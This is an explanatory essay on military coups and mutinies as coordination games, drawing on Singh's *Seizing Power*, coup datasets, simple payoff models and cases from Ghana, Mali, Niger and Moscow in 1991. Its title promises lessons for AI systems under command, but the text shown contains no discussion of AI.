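# Military coups and mutinies as coordination problems, and what they suggest about AI systems under command

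## What are coups and mutinies, and why does each soldier's choice depend on the others'?

A coup, or coup d'état, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to remove those who govern. A mutiny is a collective refusal of orders by members of an armed force, with or without the aim of taking power. In both cases, the risk to each participant depends on what the others do. Soldiers may win back pay or control of the country if most of the army joins them, but they face prison or a firing squad if they act alone. Each soldier therefore has to guess what the others will do while they are making the same guess.

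A coup is usually defined as an illegal, overt attempt by people inside the state to unseat the chief executive. This definition comes from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which compared 14 earlier lists and found coups mixed up with civil wars, protests and assassinations. The fall of Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979 does not count because Tanzania's army drove him out. A Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister in 2008 to step down does not count either, because it was not illegal. Plots and rumours are excluded because governments have reasons to invent them. When some Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor food rations, Powell and Thyne classed it as a mutiny because the police never challenged the prime minister.

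Scholars often define mutiny more narrowly. *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner, 2022) counts only revolts by serving troops whose main goal, at least at the outset, is something other than political power. This definition is hard to apply when people in the same revolt have different goals. In Sierra Leone in 1992, soldiers left the front and set out for the capital in a march that ended in a coup. The enlisted men later insisted that they had gone to mutiny, not to seize power, but their officers described the mutiny as a ruse to get the men to the capital.

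The organiser's rank usually distinguishes a mutiny from a coup, but not always. Foot soldiers organised most of the mutinies since 1945, according to *Foreign Legionnaires and Military Mutinies* (Escribà-Folch, Faulkner and Mehrl, 2025). High-ranking officers are the largest group among the coup leaders catalogued in *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026).

Loyalist forces are the units that side with the existing government or command. In Niger on 29 August 2026, they were mainly the presidential guard. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) describes young soldiers fighting them around the capital's airport and near the presidential palace until Russian troops helped the loyalists win. Observers still disagree about what to call the event. New Vision's *Niger mutiny suppressed, but questions remain over junta's cohesion* (2026) notes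 that the mutineers never made a public statement. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou treats it as a failed coup in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), and Powell and Thyne tentatively added it to their running list as a coup attempt.

### How a mutiny became a coup in Mali

On 21 March 2012 Mali's defence minister visited the barracks at Kati, just outside the capital, Bamako. The soldiers there were angry that the government had not equipped them properly to fight a Tuareg rebellion in the north. They fired into the air, the minister fled, and the soldiers mutinied. Bruce Whitehouse writes in the *Strategic Review for Southern Africa* that one contingent then took over the state broadcaster in the afternoon, and another stormed the presidential palace. According to The Conversation (2020), the soldiers had not originally meant to overthrow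 the president.

The mutineers' grievance had not changed since the morning, but by evening they had learned that hardly anyone would stop them. The World (2016) reports that they met only fleeting resistance on the march to the palace and addressed the nation on television within a few hours. The president, meanwhile, denied on Twitter that there was a coup and called the unrest an isolated "mutiny". The word mattered because an officer elsewhere in Mali had good reason to stay at his post if he believed the president. If he had just watched mutineers on state television, he had good reason to think the government was finished.

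Only eight (5%) of the 159 African mutinies that Schiel and colleagues list grew into a coup, failed or successful. But a mutiny can become a coup within days. Citizen Digital's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025) reports that a unit named CAPSAT joined protesters on 11 October 2025 after announcing that it would refuse orders to shoot them, and declared a day later that it was taking control of all the country's forces. Newsday (2025) reports that the unit's commander announced the military's takeover of the country on 14 October.

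### How many coups there are, and how many succeed

Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts in 94 countries from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a cut-off they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The 1991 Soviet coup, which deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, therefore counts as a failure.

The latest total of coup attempts on the same basis is "more than 490" since 1950, from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (July 2026). A dissertation, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, finds 245 successful coups in the same data up to 2024, so the success rate has stayed near one half. Both totals may change, because Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a broader count, lists 1,161 events from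 1945 to early 2026, including 281 conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne leave out. Of the remaining 880 events, 472 (54%) succeeded.

Mutinies are about as common. Escribà-Folch and colleagues report 474 of them worldwide between 1946 and 2018 and, by coincidence, 474 coup attempts.

### One officer's decision

Suppose an officer hears that a coup has begun and must pick a side. The payoffs below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

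| | The coup wins | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | gains 3 | loses 6 |
| He stays loyal | loses 1 | 0 |

If he thinks the coup has a chance *p* of succeeding, joining is worth 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6 to him on average, and staying loyal is worth −*p*. Joining is better when 9*p* − 6 > −*p*, which means *p* must be above 0.6. An officer who puts the chance at 55% thinks the coup is more likely to succeed than fail, but he still stays loyal because joining a failed coup would be so bad for him.

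If the plotters threaten to punish anyone who opposes them, so that a loyalist loses 4 instead of 1 when the coup wins, staying loyal is worth −4*p*. Joining is then better once 13*p* exceeds 6, or *p* is above about 46%. The historical success rate of one half lies between this cut-off and the earlier one, so an officer who went by the record alone would stay loyal without the threat and join with it.

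In general, the cut-off is the loss from joining a failed coup, divided by the sum of that loss, the gain from joining a winning coup and the loss from opposing a winning coup. A threat can therefore have the same effect as a bribe: adding 3 to the reward for joining would also have lowered the cut-off to 46%. If the government instead doubles the punishment for failed rebels to 12, the original cut-off rises from 60% to 75%. The officer's opinion of the president matters only through its effect on these payoffs, so an officer who detests the government may still defend it.

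The coup's chance of success, *p*, depends mostly on what other officers do, and they are making the same calculation. Suppose every officer in the army has the 60% cut-off. If they all expect the coup to have an 80% chance, they all join and it succeeds. If they all expect 40%, nobody joins and it fails. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, even though the army and its grievances are the same in both cases.

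This is a coordination game, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what the others choose, so more than one outcome can be stable. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh builds a theory of coups on this idea, arguing that plotters win by getting others to believe they will win.

The example simplifies the officer's position by treating his own choice as too small to change the odds, which is wrong for an officer who commands the tanks nearest the palace. It also gives him only two options, although real officers can often delay.

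### Focal points and common knowledge

If either of two outcomes can sustain itself, something has to settle which one people expect. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not agree on a plan beforehand. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon has no advantage over eleven o'clock except that each person expects the other to think of it. An option that people expect one another to choose because it stands out is called a focal point.

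On an ordinary day, obedience is the focal point for soldiers. Everyone obeyed yesterday and expects everyone else to obey today, so an army can keep serving a government that few of its soldiers like. Plotters need an alternative that stands out at least as clearly, such as following a general whom the whole army knows.

It also has to stand out to everyone at once, and each soldier has to know that it does. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a messenger tells ten colonels, one at a time, that the army will rise at six, each knows the plan but can't be sure that the others have heard it. If they hear it together around one table, each knows that the others have heard it too.

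Michael Chwe turned this into a model in 1999. In the model, as described in lecture slides from the University of Illinois, each person revolts only if enough people do, and she knows how many are enough for someone else only if that person talks to her. A small example based on these assumptions shows why it matters who talks to whom. Each of four battalion commanders, A, B, C and D, will revolt if he is sure that two others will. They talk in a ring: A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A.

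A small group of commanders who have all talked to one another can act when a larger group, in which each has talked to only some of the others, cannot. Suppose a coup needs three commanders and four are willing, but A and C have each talked only to B and D, and B and D have never talked to each other. A knows that he, B and D would be enough. But B doesn't know whether D is willing, so B's choice depends on C, and A knows nothing about C. A therefore stays put, and the other three reason the same way, so nobody moves. If D is removed and A, B and C all talk to one another, there are only three conversations instead of four, but all three commanders move, because each knows that the other two are willing and that they know this about each other.

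### Ten regiments

A unit's threshold is the number or share of others that must move before it does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter based a theory of crowds on thresholds in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person.

The officer's cut-off determines how many regiments he must see in revolt before he joins. Suppose he thinks each regiment already in revolt adds ten percentage points to the coup's chance of success. He then needs to see seven regiments if his cut-off is 60%, but only five if it is 46%.

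Suppose an army has ten regiments with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first regiment rises by itself. The second, with a threshold of 1, sees this and follows. Two regiments have now risen, which is enough for the third, and so on until the tenth rises after seeing the other nine do so. This is a cascade, in which each unit moves because it has seen or heard that others moved.

If the second regiment's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and nothing else changes, the first regiment still revolts. The second and third are now both waiting for two regiments to revolt, and they see only one, so no other regiment joins. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, but it cuts the number of regiments in revolt from ten to one.

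Granovetter made the same point with a crowd of 100 people. Nine of the ten regiments are identical in the two armies, but an observer who saw only the results would probably conclude that disloyalty was widespread in the first army and not in the second. Anyone who explains a revolt after the fact can make this mistake.

The stalled army could still rise. If all ten regiments rose at the same moment, each would have nine others beside it, at least as many as any of them requires, and none would have a reason to go back. A public signal would bring this about if all ten treated it as the moment to move. A false report that a second regiment had risen would also get all ten to rise, because the two regiments waiting for two others would join and the rest would follow in order.

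The arithmetic assumes that every regiment sees every move, that none turns back, and that all regiments count equally. None of this holds in a real army. Commanders also hide their thresholds, and may not know them until they have to choose. The example is therefore more useful for explaining why revolts surprise people than for predicting them.

### Cascade or common cause

Several units may revolt in the same week because of a common cause, meaning a shared grievance, order or design that makes them act alike without reacting to one another. For example, if the treasury fails to pay the whole army on the first of the month, ten garrisons may mutiny on the second without having heard from each other.

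The difference affects how a government can stop a revolt. Cutting the telephone lines may stop a cascade, in which units move because they expect the rebels to win, but it does nothing about the shared grievance of ten unpaid garrisons. Paying the soldiers would remove that grievance, but it may come too late if a cascade has already begun.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect. In a cascade, units rise one after another, and never sooner than news of an earlier rising could have reached them. If two distant garrisons rise within the same hour, before news could travel between them, neither rising triggered the other. But the garrisons may have secretly agreed on the date, so simultaneous risings do not prove that a grievance caused them. Staggered risings do not prove a cascade either, because the cause can reach garrisons at different times, as when an army introduces a hated rule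 one garrison at a time.

The route that news took is harder to reconstruct but is better evidence. If a cascade is at work, the order of the risings should follow the railway, the telegraph or the reach of a radio station, and a nearby garrison with a broken line should rise later than a distant one with a working line. Units that had the same grievance but no news provide the best evidence. The news made the difference if they stayed quiet until it reached them, but not if they rose without it.

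Often both matter, because the grievance sets the thresholds and the news pushes units past them. The frontline soldiers who fought in Niger's capital in August 2026 shared a grievance over heavy losses to jihadist attacks, and ABC News quotes a European diplomat as saying they were also rallying support from troops outside the city. Discontent was not new, as allAfrica describes a mutiny over supplies and living conditions at the Termit garrison in 2025. Discontent that had lasted more than a year helps explain who was ready to move, but it does little to explain why they moved that night.

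The 2017 mutiny in Côte d'Ivoire is a better test. In early January, soldiers seized Bouaké, the country's second city, and demanded bonuses and higher pay. The mutiny lasted two days and spread to about eight other cities. Soldiers elsewhere presumably wanted more money too, so there was a common cause, but the speed and order of events suggest that news from Bouaké triggered the other mutinies. The way researchers count such an episode can hide this link. Schiel and colleagues record it as one mutiny, while a database that logs each location separately makes it look like several independent ones.

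The February mutiny, by special forces at Adiaké, is easier to interpret. They mutinied because the settlement that ended the January mutiny had left them out, and they could not have had that grievance before the first mutineers won that settlement.

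## How can a few hundred soldiers take over a state?

At 4 a.m. on 23 February 1966, about 600 soldiers left Tamale in northern Ghana on what was officially a test exercise. A day later their officers turned it into a coup against President Kwame Nkrumah, who was in Beijing. The Legon Observer (1967) reprinted a passage by one of those officers, A. A. Afrifa, who wrote that they headed for Radio Ghana, the presidential compound at Flagstaff House and the seat of government at Osu Castle.

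The plotters of Ghana's 1966 coup sent 124 men to take the radio station, according to Nkrumah's own account in Modern Ghana's *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup. Nkrumah Description of events*. Presidential guards at Flagstaff House, a short distance away, held up all but eight, who went on to take the station. Nkrumah's government fell that day. He had good reason to belittle the men who overthrew him, so more than eight may have got through.

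The force that moved on Accra was a small fraction of Ghana's army, and the rest could have fought back. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) tries to explain why the rest of the army usually doesn't fight back in such cases.

Singh contrasts three views of what a coup is, which lead to different predictions. If it is a battle, the stronger or more skilful force wins. If it is an election among the officers, the side that more of them agree with wins. The historian Danny Orbach heard a colleague describe the 1944 plot against Hitler as an election in which almost every general voted for Hitler. Singh himself sees a coup as a coordination game, in which officers back the side they expect other officers to back.

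| | Bloodshed | Number of troops | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | Heavy when the sides are evenly matched | Decisive, along with weapons and skill | Matters little |
| Election | Light once the officers' preferences are clear | Matters little at the start | Decisive |
| Coordination game | Light unless both sides still look able to win | A small force is enough if others believe it has won | Matters only if it changes what officers expect of one another |

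Most coups involve few casualties, which counts against the battle view but doesn't favor either of the other two. The best evidence for choosing between those two would be unpopular coups that succeed and popular ones that fail.

Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017) associates the battle view with Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (1968), which stresses secrecy, speed and good intelligence. This is a little unfair, because Luttwak described a coup as infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to push the government out of the rest. In the preface to the 2016 edition, he calls guns "an aid to persuasion" and adds that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. Luttwak and Singh differ more over the other units in the army. Luttwak's plotters cut communications so that loyalist forces can't organise, while Singh's plotters want those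 forces to hear from them.

### How plotters make a fact

Singh calls convincing the armed forces that a coup has already succeeded "making a fact." In a 2016 interview with On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, he explained how plotters do it. They first show that the government is no longer in charge, or at least make people unsure who is. They seize the main television or radio stations and shut down the ones they aren't using so nobody can contradict them. Then they announce that they have already won.

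Plotters usually announce that they have taken power before they have. In Orbach's summary of the theory, the announcement should spend little time justifying the coup and should insist that the most important people in the army have already joined. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* adds that any remaining resistance should sound minor. The plotters also speak of "the military" taking power, although usually one faction of the military is fighting another.

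The announcement of a coup is more credible when a general shows his face on television, because he has staked his life on the outcome and viewers infer that he expects to win. In the Turkish attempt of 2016, a newsreader read an anonymous statement instead, which Singh thought was one reason the attempt lacked credibility. Plotters also occupy places such as parliament and the airport. Parliament has no tactical value, but soldiers outside it show people who is in charge.

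If the bluff works, commanders who believe that the plotters are in control support them and suppress anyone who resists. This gives the plotters the control they claimed to have.

A broadcast reaches garrisons hundreds of kilometres away at the same moment and so creates common knowledge, meaning that each garrison knows the others have heard it too. Singh's theory borrows this idea from Michael Chwe. Extra rifles from an arsenal would help the plotters only against the units they meet. Holding the transmitter is also evidence of the plotters' strength, because listeners assume that the government would have kept it if it could. Singh is unsure about social media because, as he told On the Media, Twitter spreads news quickly but privately, so a reader can't tell who else has seen a message.

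Governments can use the same method. Singh credits King Juan Carlos of Spain with defeating the 1981 coup by opposing it on television in full uniform. Plotters also find it harder to monopolise the news than they did in 1966. Luttwak warns in his 2016 preface that they can no longer gain much by seizing "the radio station", since even a very small country may have a dozen of them and broadcasting has lost ground to social media.

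### Why commanders avoid firing on fellow soldiers

The bluff would fail if loyal commanders attacked immediately. Officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or start a firefight within their own army, according to the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. They also feared a civil war. Singh told Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of a coup that neither side could finish, haunts military officers. Some officers said they had backed the side that was starting to win, although they preferred the other.

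The political scientist Barbara Geddes based a theory of military regimes on the military's wish for unity in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999). According to adambrown.info's notes on the paper, factions may disagree about whether a junta should stay in power, but all want the military to remain united. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a couple who prefer different evenings out but would both rather go together than alone. Singh later used the same game to model coups.

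In the following example, with invented payoffs, Colonel A wants the government gone and Colonel B wants to keep it.

| | B backs the coup | B backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| A backs the coup | A gets 3, B gets 2 | both get 0 |
| A backs the government | both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Suppose B, who favors the government, thinks there is a chance *p* that A will back the coup. Backing the coup is then worth 2*p* to B, and backing the government is worth 3(1 − *p*), so B joins the coup if *p* is above 60%. A, who opposes the government, makes the same calculation about B and joins if his estimate is above 40%. Their politics therefore matter only when the estimates lie between 40% and 60%. Above that range both join the coup, and below it both stay loyal.

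Now suppose the colonels' regiments will fight if they end up on opposite sides, which would be a loss of 5 for each colonel. The cut-offs move to about 53% and 47%, and the range in which politics matters shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7. The more the colonels dread fighting each other, the more each one's decision depends on what he expects the other to do, and the less it depends on his own political opinions.

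In a review of *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that the model depends on this dread. If B would rather die fighting than serve the plotters, he will resist no matter what he expects A to do, and no broadcast can change his mind. An army with enough officers like B would have to settle the matter by force.

Singh spent 300 hours interviewing participants in ten coup attempts in Ghana, often about six hours with one person, and then spoke to others who knew them. Most participants told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. But the events were decades old, and an officer who switched to the winning side may prefer to say he did it to protect his men. Some plotters convinced Singh that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but he later discovered that they had started plotting years earlier.

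### Generals, colonels and sergeants

*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) quotes Singh's definitions, which sort coups by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually lead coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, lead coups from the middle. Enlisted men, non-commissioned officers and junior officers up to captain lead coups from the bottom.

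Generals have the least need to seize a radio station, because a chief of staff can call the army's commanders into one room, tell them that the president is finished, and let each of them see the others accept it. Colonels can't summon the whole army, but they can use their own troops to seize a transmitter and bluff everyone else. Sergeants and lieutenants often have neither that authority nor troops of their own. They may have to disarm or arrest their own officers before they can act, so they are likely to need violence earlier. In Orbach's summary of the theory, coups led from below are harder and more likely to end in bloodshed.

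To test the theory, Singh, in *Seizing Power*, compiled a list of 471 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. By the definition quoted in Anderson (2016), *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, every attempt involved part of the military, police or security forces. Singh uses the same one-week threshold for success as Powell and Thyne, but also requires the new government to be substantively different. By this standard, 238 attempts (51%) succeeded. Singh found that coups were more likely to succeed when their leaders held higher rank, and that the outcomes of a country's past coups helped to predict the outcome of the next one.

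Albrecht and colleagues found a similarly large gap in their own list of 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Attempts by what they call elite officers succeeded 76.4% of the time (about 146 of 191), compared with 29% (about 83 of 286) for those by combat officers.

These success rates group coups by whether their leaders already belonged to the political elite, which only partly matches their rank. Colonel Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt counts as a combat officers' coup although a general took part, and his 1954 coup counts as an elite one because he had joined the ruling junta by then. At least one general took part in 49 of the combat officers' coups, and no general took part in 40 of the elite coups. The gap in success rates may therefore reflect the advantage of being inside the government as much as that of being a general.

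Sutton's simpler explanation is that higher-ranking officers may just control more firepower. Singh could reply that colonels command the fighting units directly, so if firepower decided coups, they ought to do at least as well as generals. That reply is reasonable but incomplete, since a general can order several colonels to move their units.

Another problem is that plotters choose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents an economic model in which plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution. Suppose generals live comfortably and wait until they have a 75% chance of success, while sergeants who expect to be arrested tomorrow will try at 30%. Generals will then succeed far more often, even if rank gives them no advantage once a coup is under way. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know what chance of success the plotters thought they had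 when they acted, and neither list of coups records that.

### Two coups in Ghana

On 17 April 1967, three junior officers tried to overthrow the National Liberation Council, the junta that had replaced Nkrumah fourteen months earlier. Lieutenant Samuel Arthur, Lieutenant Moses Yeboah and 22-year-old Second Lieutenant Osei-Poku drove to Accra with about 120 men of a reconnaissance unit based at Ho, in the Volta Region. They seized Broadcasting House. Arthur announced the coup from its studios, and the rebels then played "Guitar Boy", a hit by the Nigerian musician Victor Uwaifo, according to Ghana-Net's *Broadcasting House Accra*. The song's title was also the operation's code name.

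Arthur told the country that he had taken over its administration, according to EAUMF's *April 17, 1967*. Meanwhile, Yeboah and his men hunted the members of the junta and, after heavy fighting, killed Lieutenant General Emmanuel Kotoka, who had led the 1966 coup as a colonel. Rabinowitz reports Singh's view that Arthur's broadcast created a "fog of coup" that discouraged high-ranking officers from resisting. The attempt nearly succeeded, but mid-level officers loyal to the junta confronted and arrested the plotters. A military tribunal tried Arthur and Yeboah and had them executed.

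Five years later, on 13 January 1972, Lieutenant Colonel Ignatius Acheampong overthrew Prime Minister Kofi Busia in a bloodless coup while Busia was in London for medical treatment. Acheampong commanded the First Infantry Brigade in Accra. People heard shots near Busia's residence, but the capital was otherwise calm. Incoming planes could no longer land at the international airport, and nobody could phone or telegraph abroad. According to the BBC's *1972*, a page in its On This Day archive, Acheampong said on the radio that Busia had been dismissed and that the army had taken power.

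Both groups of plotters controlled the radio and claimed to have won. In 1967 Arthur, a lieutenant, said that he had taken over. In 1972 Acheampong, who commanded a brigade in the capital, spoke for the army. A colonel listening to both broadcasts had good reason to doubt that the rest of the army would obey Arthur, but much less reason to doubt that it would obey Acheampong. The lack of bloodshed in 1972 also fits Singh's remark to On the Media that strong plotters hardly need violence and weak ones use it to compensate.

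The other two views explain the pair almost as well. A brigade commander can call on many more than 120 men, so the battle view also favours Acheampong. The election view does too, because Busia had given the army plenty to resent. He had cut its budget by 10%, ended the officers' vehicle allowance and suggested that soldiers help with anti-cholera work, according to Kawa's *The second Ghana coup, 1972*.

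The 1967 attempt is better evidence for the coordination view because 120 men came close to taking over a country, which they could hardly have done if coups were battles. It is also hard to classify. Lieutenants belong at the bottom of the hierarchy under Singh's definitions, but Singh discusses the attempt among the coups from the middle, presumably because its leaders controlled a fighting unit. The success rates depend on many such classifications.

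### Rabinowitz's objections

Rabinowitz admires the book but thinks Singh puts too much weight on information. In Turkey in 2016, plotters got into the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a leading newspaper, and still lost. Singh replies that a station is useful only if its message is convincing and nobody else can answer it, and President Erdoğan had spoken on CNN Türk before the plotters shut it down. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it makes the theory harder to apply. If plotters need to control every channel, few will be able to convince others that they have already won in a country with dozens of channels.

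Rabinowitz's objection to Singh's reading of the 1967 coup is more damaging. The plotters controlled the message, but the coup failed because loyal officers arrested them. Rabinowitz concludes that loyalty mattered more than messaging, and she finds it odd that Singh uses the case to support his theory. He could answer that the broadcast had its intended effect on the senior officers, but that the men who made the arrests knew the plotters were bluffing. If those men knew when they confronted the plotters that they were facing a few lieutenants with 120 men, they were backing the likely winner, as the theory predicts. If they thought the coup had succeeded and resisted anyway, loyalty is the better explanation.

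Rabinowitz also argues that the success of plotters' messaging may depend first on the government's legitimacy. Plotters may find it easy to reach a microphone and be believed because the army already regards the government as illegitimate, and they may have nothing persuasive to say against a popular one. She suggests this is why several coups against the Ghanaian ruler Jerry Rawlings failed in his early years, which the book doesn't examine.

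Few countries have decades of opinion polls, so Singh studied popularity indirectly, using conditions that ought to go with a popular government. In an article for Good Authority, he wrote that coups were no less likely to succeed against democracies or in countries with high economic growth. The plotters he met in Ghana also gave little thought to how the public would react, since they were mostly convinced that people would support them. This counts against the idea that popular governments are safe. But economic growth is a poor measure of what colonels think of a president, and whether the army sees the government as legitimate is the part of Rabinowitz's argument that matters most here.

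Legitimacy can also affect a coup by shaping what officers expect each other to do. An officer who knows that the whole army despises the president will expect others to join a coup, so he may join it himself. Orbach's examples suggest that this happens. In 1944, both the German plotters and their enemies assumed that soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived, and in Japan in 1936, hardly anyone could support the rebels once the emperor had condemned them. In both cases, ideology determined which claims of victory officers could believe. This is compatible with treating a coup as a coordination game, but not with the stronger claim, which Orbach attributes to Singh, that ideology doesn't matter.

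The choice of cases is another weakness. Seven of the eight coups that Singh studies closely happened in Ghana, where officers had seen several coups and knew what a successful one looked like. Anderson doubts that the same analysis fits a country such as Chile in 1973, where a coup was a complete break with the past. Rabinowitz also questions one of the seven, Acheampong's reorganisation of his own regime in 1975, because scholars don't generally count it as a coup. The government said the change would restore the military hierarchy that the 1972 coup had destroyed, according to EAUMF's *January 13, 1972*. That makes the case useful for studying how generals coordinate, but it can't show how coups succeed, because Acheampong stayed in power.

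### Could anything refute the theory?

Nobody can observe what officers expect while a coup is under way. A historian who knows the outcome can nearly always find a moment when successful plotters looked like winners, or a fault in the broadcast of those who failed. If the only sign of a good message is that it worked, the theory can explain any outcome. Singh risks this problem when he attributes the failure of Hugo Chávez's coup in Venezuela, which had widespread support, to the plotters' garbled message.

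The coordination account would be weakened if commanders who believed that the plotters had won often fought them anyway, or if small forces did no better after a convincing broadcast than after none. A researcher could test the second possibility by grading how convincing each broadcast was before looking up how the coup ended. Singh has already named most of the criteria: a senior officer who gives his name, a claim that the coup has succeeded, and no rival station on the air. The researcher could also compare garrisons that could receive the broadcast with those that couldn't.

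Singh's statistics are a weaker test. They would have counted against his theory if lieutenants had succeeded as often as generals. But rank and past outcomes are the only two measures that support it, as Sutton notes, and both have other explanations. Rabinowitz doubts the second altogether, arguing that officers can blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters, especially when the new leader commands respect. An officer may think so himself, but a record of failure still gives him reason to worry that his colleagues don't. The case for the theory therefore depends mostly on the interviews and on episodes such as the one in 1967, in which a tiny force got further than its strength could explain.

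### Do coups spread from one country to another?

If a successful coup makes officers expect the next one to succeed, a coup in a neighbouring country might have the same effect. The South African scholar Ruth First suggested in 1970 that soldiers may soon copy what soldiers in other countries have done, as Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious* recalls. The idea returned after February 2021, when six coups succeeded and three failed within about a year, compared with an average of two successful coups a year from 2015 to 2020. The UN secretary-general spoke of an epidemic, and Ghana's president spoke of a contagion.

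*The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh, 2022) argues that both were wrong. The eight countries involved were among those with the most coup attempts since 1950. Sudan had had 16 and Burkina Faso nine, so their officers didn't need foreign examples to show them that a coup could work. West African plotters told Singh that they knew about coups elsewhere but considered them irrelevant to their own plans.

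This fits the coordination view. A colonel in Burkina Faso needs to know whether other Burkinabé officers will join him. He can learn little about that from a coup in Guinea and much more from a past coup in his own army.

Singh also cites *Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018), which found no evidence that coups spread from country to country, although protests and strikes do. According to the paper, earlier research that found contagion could not rule out that coup-prone countries simply lie close together or that a shock hit several of them at once. The study therefore used extreme bounds analysis, running nearly 1.2 million versions of a model with different assumptions and control variables to see whether a result survived.

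Singh also rejects the most obvious common cause, insurgent violence in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara. That violence was at its deadliest in 2015, but the region had only one coup attempt from 2015 to 2020. He thinks the cluster was a coincidence among countries that were already vulnerable because they had recent successful coups, low incomes and governments neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian.

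A coincidence on this scale is less surprising than it sounds. There have been about 3.7 coup attempts a year since the Cold War. If they occurred independently at that rate, the chance of nine or more would be about 1.4% in any one year, but the chance of at least one such year in thirty would be about a third.

The argument is weaker on penalties. Good Authority suggests that plotters may have learned from recent successes that other countries won't meaningfully punish a coup. Singh himself writes that the international norm against coups has eroded, partly because governments enforce it inconsistently. If officers in Niger see that Mali's junta got off lightly, a coup looks less risky to them even though they have learned nothing about how to carry one out. One coup would then make another more likely, which is a kind of contagion.

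The cluster also lasted more than a year. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that Africa had eleven successful coups between 2020 and 2025, often with crowds cheering in the streets. Most of the countries fit Singh's list of vulnerabilities, but Gabon, where soldiers seized power in 2023, fits it poorly because it is one of the richer countries in Africa and had no recent history of successful coups.

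## What decided coups in which most units waited to see who would win?

An officer who hears that a coup has begun can usually put off choosing a side. He can keep his men in barracks, ask for his orders in writing or ignore the telephone. A waiting unit commits to neither side until the likely winner is clear. Suppose the officer whose cut-off for joining was 60% can also wait. The payoffs are again invented.

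| | The coup wins | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| He joins at once | gains 3 | loses 6 |
| He defends the government | loses 1 | 0 |
| He waits, then follows the winner | 0 | loses 0.5 |

If he gives the coup a chance *p* of succeeding, waiting is worth −0.5(1 − *p*) to him. He prefers waiting to defending the government once *p* exceeds one third, and prefers joining to waiting only once *p* exceeds about 65%. Without the option to wait, he would defend the government below 60% and join the coup above it, so the option draws away far more would-be defenders than would-be rebels. But if victorious plotters punished waiting as harshly as opposing them, with a loss of 1, waiting would never be his best choice.

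When most units wait, the side that can win without them benefits. Plotters who already hold the capital benefit when the rest of the army stays in barracks. If they still have to storm a building, they need troops willing to do it, so a shortage of defenders may not help them. The four coups below ended differently, which helps show how waiting can affect the outcome, but they were hand-picked and can't show how often it helps either side.

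### Moscow, August 1991

On the afternoon of 18 August 1991, a delegation arrived at Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday villa in Crimea, where the KGB had just cut the telephones. The delegates told him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers, and he refused. At six the next morning, state radio and television announced that he was ill and that an emergency committee was in charge. Its eight members included the defence minister, Marshal Dmitry Yazov, and the heads of the KGB and the interior ministry. Tanks entered Moscow that morning.

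The plotters started with unusually strong support from senior officers. Rabinowitz writes in The Strategy Bridge that all the high-level officers supported the coup. This is a slight overstatement, because the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed it.

But the committee left Boris Yeltsin free. Russians had elected him president of the largest Soviet republic in June. Commandos from the KGB's Alpha Group waited near his country house that morning, but nobody ordered them to arrest him, and he drove to the Russian parliament building, known as the White House. Early in the afternoon he climbed onto a tank outside it and called the takeover illegal. At the committee's press conference a few hours later, cameras caught the trembling hands of Gennady Yanayev, the vice-president who had taken Gorbachev's place. The evening news on state television, which the plotters controlled,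 then showed Yeltsin on the tank. Commanders across the country learned that someone in the capital was openly defying the committee, and each could assume that the others had seen it too.

Several commanders in Moscow obeyed only the orders that did not commit them to either side. General Pavel Grachev moved his paratroopers into the city as instructed and stayed in touch with Yeltsin's camp. By the evening of 20 August, tens of thousands of people stood around the White House. The committee planned to storm it before dawn with Alpha, paratroopers and interior ministry troops. General Alexander Lebed, one of Grachev's deputies, had inspected the barricades and warned of heavy bloodshed. None of these forces attacked. Three men died that night when protesters trapped a column of armoured vehicles in a nearby underpass. In the morning Yazov ordered the troops out of the capital, and Gorbachev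 was back in Moscow early on 22 August.

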